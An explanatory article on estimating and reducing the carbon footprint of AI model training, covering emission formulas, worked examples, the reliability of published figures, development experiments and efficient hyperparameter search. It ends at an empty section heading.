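# Reducing the carbon footprint of AI models: training practices, architectures, hardware and policy

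## What is an AI model's carbon footprint, and how is it calculated?

An AI model's carbon footprint is the amount of greenhouse gas released by building and using it. Most of this gas comes from the power stations that supply data centres, the buildings full of computers where developers train and run models. The rest comes mainly from making the computers. Researchers give the total in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which counts each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

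Hugging Face is the main public library of freely downloadable models. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training the 5,227 models there with more than 5,000 downloads each released about 60,000 tonnes of CO2e, give or take 24,000. A small cement plant emits about that much in half a year. The estimate excludes closed commercial models.

### Training, inference and hardware

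A model consists largely of parameters, adjustable numbers that a program combines with an input to compute an output. Small language models have a few billion parameters and the largest have more than a trillion. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Training sets a model's parameters. The computer predicts each next token in a passage of text, compares each prediction with the real token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. The first and usually largest stage, called pre-training, uses broad data. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters at a given moment, so that they can resume a run if it crashes. Other people can also start from a checkpoint instead of from random numbers. Training a model further for a narrower purpose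 is called fine-tuning.

Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. Each output takes little energy compared with training, but the total grows for as long as people use the model. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) reported in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that inference took about three-fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning in sample weeks from 2019, 2020 and 2021.

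Both kinds of work run mostly on accelerators, chips built to do many calculations in parallel. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia's P100, V100, A100 and H100 are successive generations of GPU. Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

A model's operational emissions come from generating the electricity used by its chips and their data centre. Its embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware and buildings. Analysts usually spread embodied emissions over the hardware's working life and assign each job a share based on the hours it uses the hardware. Corporate carbon accounts make a similar distinction, classing emissions from purchased electricity as "Scope 2" and those from hardware manufacturing as part of "Scope 3". The review *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that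 published assessments of AI rarely quantify the Scope 3 part.

Leaving out embodied emissions significantly understates the footprint of training a model. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimates that embodied emissions made up between 12% and 58% of the training footprint for models released over the past decade, with a median of 23%. The share varies mostly because some countries' electricity is cleaner than others'. Cleaner electricity reduces operational emissions but not those from making the chips, so the embodied share rises. The calculation below covers only operational emissions, as most published figures do.

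### From parameters and tokens to tonnes

The calculation begins with a count of arithmetic, in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the usual rule of thumb. To process one token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Computing how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much work, so four more. Hence:

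training computation (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference needs only the first two operations, so its total computation matches that of training once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training.

The rule leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, this computation adds a fraction equal to the passage length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). For a width of 4,096, the addition is 8% for passages of 4,096 tokens and about 200% for passages of 100,000 tokens. The rule therefore suits ordinary pre-training but not training on very long documents.

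Regulators use the rule too. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of models whose training computation exceeds certain amounts, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the rule as one of two ways to estimate that computation. The rule remains fairly accurate at larger scale. For Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, it gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the developers' more detailed count in *Apertus* (2025) is 6.74 × 10^24.

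The next step turns operations into time:

accelerator-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip's maximum operations per second. It depends on the number format, and halving the bits per number typically doubles it. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

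Hours then become energy, and energy becomes emissions:

energy = accelerator-hours × power per accelerator × PUE

emissions = energy × carbon intensity

The power figure for each chip should include its share of the power used by the rest of the server, such as memory, fans and network links. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.1 means cooling and power conversion add 10% to the computing equipment's energy use. Carbon intensity is the emissions per unit of electricity, in grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour.

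Suppose developers train a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. They use H100 chips, which have a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. Each chip draws 1 kW, including its share of the server's power, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.1.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP |
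| Accelerator-hours | 8.4 × 10^22 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600) | about 59,000 |
| Energy | 59,000 h × 1 kW × 1.1 | about 65 MWh |
| Emissions at 400 g/kWh | 65 MWh × 0.40 t/MWh | about 26 t CO2e |
| Emissions at 50 g/kWh | 65 MWh × 0.05 t/MWh | about 3 t CO2e |

The higher intensity is close to the recent United States average, and the lower one is typical of a grid that burns little fossil fuel.

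The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 provides a check on this estimate, since it has the same number of parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 184,320 hours on A100 chips at 400 W each, and emissions of 31.2 tonnes. Given the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, those hours imply a utilisation of about 41%, so 40% is a fair assumption for a well-run job. Multiplying the hours by 400 W and a PUE of 1.1 gives 81 MWh, which at the US average of 385 g/kWh produces 31.2 tonnes. Meta had used the same PUE and grid average for the previous generation in *LLaMA* (2023). The 400 W is the rated power of the chip alone, so including the rest of the server would raise the result.

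Parameter count alone is a poor guide to emissions. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) lists 52 tonnes for OLMo 2 7B and 420 tonnes for Llama 3.1 8B, although the two models are similar in size.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

Utilisation is the hardest input for outsiders to guess. Morand and colleagues estimated an average of about 27% by comparing reported training times with theoretical ones. At that rate, the 7-billion-parameter model would need 87,000 hours instead of 59,000, and its emissions on the dirtier grid would rise from 26 to 38 tonnes. The European Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples.

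Some formulas hide the energy wasted by low utilisation. Wang and colleagues divide the running time by a chip's utilisation but also multiply its rated power by utilisation. The two cancel, so a badly organised run appears to use no more energy than a good one. This would be right only if chips drew power in proportion to useful work, and they use nearly as much electricity waiting as calculating. According to figures in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), the V100 chips that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, achieved 24.6 of a possible 125 trillion FLOP per second, about 20%. Each drew 330 W including its share of the server's power, compared with a rated 300 W for the chip alone.

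A lower FLOP count does not guarantee lower energy use, because one access to main memory takes roughly 6,000 times the energy of one 16-bit operation. Patterson and colleagues also cite models that ran faster than competing models while performing 2.4 times as many operations.

Interruptions also add to the footprint. Wang and colleagues include a multiplier for restarts, debugging and warm-up, which the simple formula lacks. For example, the main Apertus run used around 6 million GPU-hours before counting failures, downtime and early performance problems. With these overheads, *Apertus* gives a realistic plan of 90 days on 4,096 chips, which comes to 8.8 million GPU-hours, or about 5 GWh at 560 W per chip.

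The result also depends on the carbon intensity used. *OLMo* (2024) reports zero emissions for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on LUMI, a hydropowered supercomputer, and 70 tonnes for its twin, trained on an ordinary grid. With a published estimate of 24 g/kWh for hydropower, the first figure would have been about 3.5 tonnes. Companies can also subtract renewable energy they have bought. Training two Llama 4 models took 7.38 million H100-hours, for which *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) repeats Meta's two totals: 1,999 tonnes based on the local grid ("location-based") and zero after matching with renewable purchases ("market-based"). The 26 and 3 tonnes in the worked example are location-based.

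### Four factors and a 747-fold cut

Lowering any term in the formula lowers emissions. In 2022, Patterson and colleagues, most of them engineers at Google, grouped the ways to do this under four names. "Model" means choosing an architecture that needs less computation for the same quality, and "machine" means choosing a chip that does more computation per watt. "Mechanisation" means moving from a company's own server room to an efficient cloud data centre, which lowers PUE. "Map" means picking a location with cleaner electricity. They credited the four together with cutting energy by a factor of up to 100 and emissions by a factor of up to 1,000, and on that basis forecast that worldwide training emissions would shrink within the decade.

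In their main demonstration, they compared the 2017 training of the Transformer, a translation model with about 0.2 billion parameters, with the 2021 training of Primer, an equally accurate successor.

| Factor | 2017 baseline | 2021 choice | Cut | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Transformer | Primer | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Machine | Nvidia P100 | Google TPU v4 | 13.7 | 57 |
| Mechanisation | Average data centre, PUE 1.6 | Google cloud data centre | 1.4 | 83 |
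| Map | Average electricity, 488 g/kWh | Google's Oklahoma site | 9 | 747 |

The factors as printed multiply to 725, and the difference from 747 is rounding.

The arithmetic is correct, but the starting point makes the total larger than most developers could hope to achieve. Nvidia designed the P100 for graphics, and in 2017 it released the V100, which it designed with machine learning in mind. Patterson and colleagues fault an earlier estimate by other researchers for using the P100 when the V100 was available. Measurements in their 2021 paper show that the V100 did about 3.3 times as much work per watt as the P100, though on a different model. A developer who started with V100s in a cloud data centre would have had a machine factor of about 4 and no mechanisation factor, for a total nearer 160 than 747. If that developer had also been using clean power already, the total would have been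 about 17.

The quantities were also small. Training the original Transformer on P100s in an average data centre used 316 kWh and released about 0.14 tonnes, roughly a ninth of one passenger's share of a return flight between San Francisco and New York. A 747-fold cut on a job that small is a poor guide to models that use thousands of times more energy, which nobody would have chosen to train on the 2017 set-up.

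### GPT-3 and GLaM: energy or location?

The second comparison in the 2022 article has a more realistic baseline. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion parameters, on 10,000 V100s in a Microsoft cloud data centre with a PUE of 1.10. The run lasted 14.8 days and used 1,287 MWh, which gives 552 tonnes at the US average of 429 g/kWh. About a year and a half later, Google trained GLaM, which scored higher than GPT-3, on TPU v4 chips in Oklahoma. Training it used 456 MWh and released 40 tonnes.

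From GPT-3 to GLaM, emissions fell by a factor of about 14. Energy use fell by a factor of 2.8, and carbon intensity fell by a factor of 4.9, to 88 g/kWh. Measured as a ratio, location therefore reduced emissions more than engineering did. In tonnes, the split depends on which change is counted first. If Google had run GLaM on average US electricity, it would have released 196 tonnes, so 356 of the 512 tonnes saved would count as an energy saving and 156 as a location saving. If OpenAI had instead moved GPT-3 to Oklahoma, that would have saved 439 tonnes, leaving 73 for GLaM's lower energy use. Neither order is the correct one, which is a good reason to distrust claims that a practice "accounts for" a specific number of tonnes of a combined saving.

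The energy part can be divided further. GLaM is a mixture of experts, an architecture that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case at most 95 billion of 1.2 trillion. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that only the active parameters of such models belong in the formula. With 600 billion training tokens, GLaM's computation comes to about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23. The architecture therefore improved the model's quality rather than reducing its computation, and the whole 2.8-fold energy saving must have come from the newer chips and the software that ran on them.

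Developers could have used that gain to save energy. *GLaM* (2021) also reports that after 280 billion tokens, training had used 213 MWh and released 18.7 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues estimate that about half the full run would have been enough to match GPT-3. Stopping there would have cut energy use sixfold compared with GPT-3. Less computation would have contributed a factor of about 2, and better chips and software about 3.

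In 2022, Patterson and colleagues called the 88 g/kWh figure "gross", but their figures already subtract clean energy that Google bought on the same grid in the same hour, and the GLaM paper labels the same number "net". Part of the saving attributed to location may therefore come from Google's power contracts. For Iowa, the 2021 paper gives 80 g/kWh with Google's wind purchases and 478 g/kWh without them. The second figure is above the US average, so a developer who moved a training run from an average US grid to Iowa's without buying wind power would have raised its emissions.

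## How reliable are published emission figures?

Developers and researchers calculate most published emission figures rather than measure them, and the methods differ in quality. This table ranks the kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Source of the energy figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Physical power meter | A device between the server and its socket records the electricity drawn | Cooling and power conversion in the building |
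| Software meter | A program reads power sensors built into the chips | Power-supply losses, fans, other parts without sensors, and the building |
| Reported chip-hours | Hours multiplied by the chip's rated power | Changes in power draw during the job, and usually the rest of the server |
| FLOP count | Computation divided by an assumed speed, then multiplied by rated power | The actual running time as well as the actual power |
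| Self-reported model card | Any of these methods, often unstated | Often the hardware, location and method, so that nobody can check the figure |

None of these methods covers embodied emissions, and none includes failed or trial runs unless someone adds them.

### Power meters and software meters

López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest kind of evidence in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*. They connected a wattmeter to an entire server, read it every second, and trained the same image-recognition model repeatedly while varying the software or the hardware, so any difference in energy between runs must come from what they varied. But they metered only part of the first pass through the training images and counted images processed per joule. A setting that saves energy on each image but needs more passes to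 reach the same accuracy would therefore look more efficient than it is.

Most developers measure energy use with software. The best-known tool is CodeCarbon, a free program that repeatedly records the power reported by a computer's processors. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) checked it against a plug-in energy meter while running inference with 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on one desktop workstation. CodeCarbon's readings were 20–30% too low throughout, so the true energy use was about 1.25 to 1.4 times what it reported.

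Fischer also tested the simpler method used by online calculators, which multiply running time by a fixed power, here 300 W for the GPU. The results ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high. They were too high for small models, which left the GPU partly idle, and too low for large ones, which pushed the whole machine to as much as 534 W. For mid-sized models, the fixed figure happened to be nearly right. CodeCarbon is still the better tool for comparing models, because its errors were always in the same direction.

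Sensors cause little of CodeCarbon's error. Nvidia's documentation suggests a margin of ±5% for its GPUs, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) gives a margin of about 2 W for Intel's processors but reports that GPU sensors vary considerably between models. Most of the error must come from parts that have no sensor. Switching to another software meter is unlikely to eliminate it, since *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which CodeCarbon came closest to wall meters.

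Sensor readings that omit part of a machine's power use can also distort claims about savings. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) compared GPU sensors with external meters on two machines. The two readings rose and fell together, but the external one was higher by a constant amount, the base power of the rest of the computer. If that amount were 100 W and a new technique cut the sensor reading from 400 W to 200 W, the developer would report a saving of 50%, but the machine's real consumption would have fallen by 40%, from 500 W to 300 W. In Fischer's tests, the missing part grew with the load, which would distort such a comparison less.

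Fischer's percentages come from one workstation running trained models, so they can't be used to correct estimates for training in a data centre. Plug-in meters are also impractical there, so operators need power strips that meter each outlet, or monitoring across their own fleets like that used by Google to measure the energy use of its Gemini assistant.

### Estimates made from outside

Anyone without access to the machines has to estimate energy use from reported chip-hours or, failing that, from a FLOP count and a guess at the utilisation. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* shows how much the energy per operation can vary with utilisation. It tested training steps on six types of GPU at different batch sizes (the number of text passages the chip processes at once). On an A100, a batch of 128 gave a utilisation of 28% and drew 307 W. A batch of one gave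 0.4% but still drew 189 W, so each useful operation took roughly 40 times as much energy.

The method works much better for large training runs, because they use big batches. A separate linear fit for each GPU, number format and batch size predicted power from utilisation to within about 1%. A FLOP-based estimate is therefore reasonable for a large, well-organised run on known hardware. It is weakest for small or improvised jobs, which include much fine-tuning.

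Location is another common source of error. Using their general method, Morand and colleagues estimate 220 tonnes for BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, while the published account gives 50 to 80 tonnes. They attribute the difference to their assumptions about where the training took place and how clean the electricity was. Estimates can also be too low. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Wang and colleagues estimate 1,010 tonnes, while Meta disclosed 1,900.

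Close agreement between an estimate and a disclosure is weaker evidence of accuracy when both rest on the same assumption. Wang and colleagues estimated 33 tonnes for the smallest Llama 2 model, close to the 31 tonnes Meta disclosed. But both calculations multiplied chip-hours by rated power, so they would agree even if the chips didn't draw their rated power.

### An estimate 88 times too high

The best-known error in this field is a 2019 estimate of the emissions from a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many model designs and keeps the best. Google researchers had used the search to find the Evolved Transformer, a faster version of the Transformer. Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated the search's emissions at 284 tonnes of CO2e, about what five cars emit over their lifetimes. Patterson and colleagues later gave the actual figure as 3.2 tonnes.

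Most of the error came from overestimating the amount of computation. Google's program had compared designs on a small substitute task and scaled up only the ones it selected. Strubell's team did not run the program and assumed that it had tested every design at full size, which made their estimate of the computation 18.7 times too large. Patterson and colleagues concede that Google's original paper had described the substitute task "subtly".

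A further factor of about 5 came from the hardware and the data centre. Strubell's team assumed P100 chips in an average data centre on average US electricity, whereas Google had used its own TPUs in its own data centre. The carbon intensity of the electricity explains almost none of this factor, because the search used 7.5 MWh and emitted 3.2 tonnes, which is 427 g/kWh, nearly the same as the US average of 429.

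Other researchers then compounded the mistake by treating the search's emissions as those from training one model. Developers run a search once and can train the resulting design many times. Training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer took 120 TPU-hours, cost about $40 and released less than 2.4 kg, roughly 120,000 times less than the 284 tonnes estimated for the search. *The Hidden AI Race* (Agarwal and Chakraborti, 2025) still cites the 2019 work as showing that training a single model can emit as much as five cars.

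The correction also has a weakness, since it relies on Google's internal records and three of its authors had an interest in a low number because they had designed the Evolved Transformer. But they knew what the program had run, which Strubell's team could only guess, and their explanation of the 18.7-fold error is specific enough to be convincing.

### Two studies of public model repositories

Hugging Face gives developers a field for emissions on each model card, the page that describes a model, but few fill it in. Wang and colleagues found the field on 2,422 of 2.1 million repositories. Among the 5,227 popular models in their study, 338 disclosed emissions somewhere, and the researchers rejected 46 of those figures as unreliable or implausible. One card for a 7-billion-parameter Nvidia model listed 5,380 tonnes, nearly ten times the figure for GPT-3, although the Nvidia model used about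 a hundredth of the computation. Another card listed 0.04 grams, about the emissions from running a single GPU for one second.

To cover the rest, Wang and colleagues sorted repositories by how much their developers had disclosed. About one in nine had enough detail on hardware, hours or FLOP for a direct calculation. For another 40%, the researchers estimated emissions from FLOP, using a formula fitted to better-documented models. The remaining half listed a parameter count at most, so the researchers used a formula based on size or the average of similar models.

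Formulas for estimating emissions were tested by hiding information about well-documented models and estimating their emissions again. The median error was 57% when the FLOP count was kept and 99% when only the parameter count was kept. Guessing zero every time would have given an error of 100%, so an estimate for a single poorly documented model is of very little use. The total across all models is more reliable, because poorly documented models contribute only about 7% of it.

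The study also finds that fine-tuned models released about 1.6 times as much CO2e per unit of computation as foundation models, the general-purpose models that others adapt. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning more often takes place on small, inefficient clusters. This is plausible, but their formula alone could produce the same result. It assumes that emissions rise with computation to the power of 0.83, so smaller jobs automatically get higher emissions per operation. A job one-twentieth the size gets about 1.7 times as much. For models whose emissions were estimated with this formula, the gap therefore partly reflects an assumption carried over from other models. In any case, fine-tuned models account for only about 4,000 of the 60,000 tonnes.

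Agarwal and Chakraborti relied on developers' self-reported emission figures. They collected model cards for repositories started between January 2019 and June 2024 and used a language model to extract the figures from the text. They corrected cases where developers had entered the same number in different units in different places. They then fitted a regression to estimate how emissions vary with each factor when the other included factors are held constant. Over 17 rounds, they removed the data points that most influenced the result, leaving 782.

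Emissions rose with the number of parameters and the number of commits (saved changes to a repository). The regression uses logarithms of emissions. If these are natural logarithms, the assumption that gives the smaller effects, ten times as many parameters were associated with 2.4 times the emissions, and ten times as many commits with 9 times. University models emitted about 100 times as much as otherwise similar models from unclassified organisations, and community projects emitted about a tenth as much. Company models showed no statistically significant difference.

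These are correlations, as Agarwal and Chakraborti acknowledge, yet they recommend "limiting unnecessary updates". A commit may only correct a spelling mistake in the description, which uses almost no energy. Big projects have many commits and do a lot of training, so commits and emissions rise together even if neither affects the other. A team that committed changes less often but trained just as much would emit the same amount.

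The differences between organisations are similarly hard to interpret. A university that pre-trains a model from scratch will emit far more than a hobbyist who fine-tunes one, whatever their working habits. Hugging Face's template has fields for the type of training (pre-training or fine-tuning), location and hardware, but the regression includes none of these. It therefore cannot separate the effect of an organisation's practices from the effects of its type of training, hardware and electricity grid. The sample also includes only developers who chose to report their emissions, and they may not be typical.

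Parameter count is the only factor here with a clear causal link to emissions, through the FLOP formula. To find out whether another factor affects emissions, researchers would need to run the same job twice, changing only that factor, and meter both runs.

### What a developer should report

An emissions total in tonnes is almost impossible to check on its own. Morand and colleagues propose a standard table of facts about the final training run, which would let other people recalculate its emissions. The items in their table are listed below. Where Wang and colleagues counted disclosures of an item, the list also gives the share of the 5,227 popular models whose developers disclosed it.

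| Item | What it allows others to check | Share disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | Rated power and peak speed | 18% (GPUs) |
| Number of chips | Total chip-hours | 8% |
| Training time | Total chip-hours | 3% |
| How heavily the job used the hardware | Actual power draw | Not counted |
| Server model, processors and memory | Power of the rest of the server, and embodied emissions | Not counted |
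| Type of data centre and its PUE | Cooling and power conversion | Not counted |
| Country or state | Carbon intensity | 1% |

Developers should add four things to this list:

- the electricity used, in kilowatt-hours, and whether it came from a physical meter, a software meter or a calculation (only 15 of the 5,227 models came with an electricity figure)
- the carbon intensity applied, and whether it subtracts purchases of renewable energy
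- the numbers of parameters and training tokens, so that others can compare the chip-hours with the FLOP count
- which runs the total covers, with separate figures for the final training run, failed runs and any architecture search.

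## How can developers run fewer and shorter training runs?

Published emission figures usually cover only the run that produced the released model. Before that run, developers train many other models to choose settings, compare datasets and test design changes, and some of these runs fail. In the most detailed recent account, these experiments emitted more than four times as much CO2e as the final runs. Cutting back on experiments can therefore save more than shortening the final run.

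### How much of the footprint comes from experiments?

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* reports the energy use and emissions of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo language models, which have between 20 million and 13 billion active parameters. The 813 development runs used 459 MWh and released 159 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The final runs used 913 MWh and released 312 tonnes, and making the hardware added 22 tonnes. Development therefore accounted for about a third of the energy used in training. About 70% of development emissions came from work on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The 375 experiments at the 7-billion size averaged about 0.5 MWh each, while the full run for OLMo 2 7B took 157 MWh, so nearly all of the experiments must have been short.

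Development probably used more than a third of the energy, because the "final" total includes six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Reclassifying their 84 MWh raises development's share to 40%.

Development's share was far higher for the institute's next generation, Olmo 3, which comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) attributes 2,757 tonnes to development and 647 to the final runs. Generating artificial training text added 675 tonnes and making the hardware added 172, for a total of 4,251. The paper puts the earlier OLMo share at about 50% of total computation, but the earlier paper's figures give 41% of GPU-hours, so the rise to 82% for Olmo 3 is steeper than the newer paper suggests.

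Estimated total emissions were more than eight times those of the earlier models, partly because the estimation method changed. The new estimate multiplies GPU power by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment, which the old one left out. Without that factor, the increase would be about fivefold.

| Olmo 3 training stage | All GPU-hours | Development GPU-hours | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
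| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 2.79 million | 68% |
| Mid-training (a shorter stage on selected data) and data mixing | 2.48 million | 2.42 million | 97% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.30 million | 0.28 million | 93% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.07 million | 0.07 million | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 1.30 million | 92% |
| Total | 8.34 million | 6.85 million | 82% |

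Pre-training experiments and data mixing took three-quarters of the development hours, so they offer the most room for savings. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and learns from those that a program marks as correct, took another fifth. It is also why the final stages of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 98 MWh, 17 times as much energy as those of the ordinary version (6 MWh). Pre-training the model that both versions share took far more energy, 1,423 MWh.

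The table doesn't separate failed runs from useful experiments, so it doesn't show how much of the 82% was avoidable. Some experiments save energy by preventing a bad full-length run.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates from company accounts that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. For the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, it estimates 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest includes spending on experiments, basic research and generating training text. The shares of energy use may differ from these shares of spending, because chips tend to do less work per hour in experiments than in final runs.

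Experiments made up a much smaller share of an older project. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) describes four Arabic language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The project included only pre-training, not the later stages in the table above. Experiments on small models used 10.7 MWh and the main training used 41.6 MWh. The experiments released only 0.65 tonnes because they ran in Luxembourg, where the carbon intensity of electricity was 60 g/kWh. Most of the main training ran in the United Arab Emirates, at 600 g/kWh, and released 23.7 tonnes. At that higher intensity, the experiments would have released 6.4 tonnes, as much as the team's twelve return flights between Paris and Abu Dhabi.

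Developers can avoid repeating experiments by accident. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues, 2026) recommends software that links every run to the exact version of the code that produced it. The checklist is for weather and climate researchers, who rarely publish such records. It cites a survey of twelve leading models, of which nine had a computation figure for the final run only and three had none.

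### Finding good settings with less training

Many experiments are searches for good hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, such as the batch size and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Grid search tries every combination of chosen values, so five values for each of six settings would take 15,625 runs. Random search draws combinations at random until the budget runs out. It usually does better than a grid of the same size because only a few settings matter much. A five-by-five grid of batch sizes and learning rates tests only five learning rates in 25 runs, while random search can test 25.

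Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next combination of hyperparameters. This makes each run more informative, but some runs can't start until others finish.

On easy problems, the choice between these methods hardly matters. *ExaTune* (2026) compares them with an exhaustive search on a small census dataset. Random search scored 0.8585 after trying 0.14% of the combinations, almost as high as the 0.8592 from trying all of them. Bayesian search scored 0.8587 but released slightly more CO2e than random search, 0.68 grams against 0.61. Results from a model this small are weak evidence about language models.

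Larger savings come from abandoning weak candidates before they finish. In successive halving, the developer trains many candidates briefly, drops the worst, trains the survivors for longer and repeats. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example that keeps a third of the candidates each time:

1. Train 27 candidates for 8 epochs (passes through the data).
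2. Train the best 9 for 24 epochs.
3. Train the best 3 for 72 epochs and keep the winner.

Each round takes 216 epochs, for a total of 648. Training all 27 candidates for 72 epochs each would take 1,944, three times as many. If the remaining candidates resume from saved checkpoints instead of restarting, the total falls to 504.

*Spend More to Save More (SM2)* (Geißler, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured the GPU energy of such a search on three small models. The search started with eight batch sizes and tested learning rates along the way.

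| Model | Search and final training | One ordinary run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 45.8 Wh | 26.0 Wh | 1.8 |
| Household energy forecaster | 14.8 Wh | 16.4 Wh | 0.9 |
| Small language model | 40.7 Wh | 69.4 Wh | 0.6 |

The paper inverts the last two ratios and concludes that the search saves energy only if it replaces at least two manual trials. Its measurements show that the search used less energy than a single ordinary run for two of the three models. This is possible because the search also favoured batch sizes that used less energy per epoch. Including energy in the selection score cut the search's energy use by 8% to 47% but made the language model's predictions worse. A search twice as wide used as much energy as five or six ordinary runs.

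Successive halving can drop a candidate that starts slowly but would have won in the end. Hyperband reduces this risk by running several searches, some with many short trials and others with fewer, longer ones. Successive halving also leaves chips idle, because every candidate in a round must finish before the next round begins. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes an asynchronous version that keeps all the chips busy by promoting a candidate as soon as enough results are in. This version decides on less evidence, so it can promote a candidate that later results would have ruled out.

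In the largest recent test, *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training*, Isik, Fahrbach and colleagues at Google (2025) studied models that predict clicks on advertisements. Users' behaviour changes from day to day, and these changes affect a model's error more than the choice of settings does. The researchers therefore compared candidates with one another on the same days and predicted each one's final performance. On 24 days of public data, their best method needed as little as a tenth of the training and lost less than 0.1% in quality, about the variation from retraining the same model with different random numbers.

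A test in a production system with about 100 times as much data used only a simpler version of the method, and it halved the computation. The tenfold figure also leaves out the extra model trained to sort the data for the predictions. A twofold saving is the safer expectation for a large system.

### Using small models to plan large ones

For a large language model, even a few full-length trials are too expensive. Developers would like to tune a small model and copy its settings, but the best learning rate normally changes with a model's width. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) solved much of this problem in *Tensor Programs V*, which introduced muTransfer. The method works in three steps:

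1. Rescale the starting parameters and the learning rate of each layer according to width, so that a training step has a similar effect at every width.
2. Search for the best settings on a narrow model.
3. Copy those settings to the wide model and train it once.

Researchers tuned a 40-million-parameter model and copied the settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which then outperformed the published model of the same size. The search used 7% of the computation needed to pre-train the large model, whereas a single full-length trial at that size would have used 100%.

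muTransfer does not reliably carry over settings that prevent a model from memorising its data, such as weight decay. It is also weaker when the large model has more layers as well as wider ones. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Don't be lazy* and found that the best learning rate shifted with depth under several existing methods. Their extended rule corrected the shift and reached the same quality with 12% to 34% less computation.

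Small models can also show whether a large run is worth starting. The developer trains a series of them, records the prediction error (called the loss) of each, and fits a curve known as a scaling law:

loss ≈ E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fit determines the other five numbers, including E, the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. Developers can then predict the large model's loss by putting its planned N and D into the formula.

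In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used small models to predict the test scores of two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first predicted the larger models' loss, then converted it into test scores. Training the small models took 1% of the computation used for the larger ones. The predictions were within two percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests.

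Scores on other tests are harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published results and found that scores followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. Scaling laws therefore predict a model's loss more reliably than its performance on a particular task.

Predicting results from small runs also does not guarantee a small development footprint. The OLMo developers used scaling-law experiments to choose their settings and data, and the 813 runs counted above include those experiments. Such experiments save energy only when they replace larger runs that the developer would otherwise have carried out.

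### Getting several models from one run

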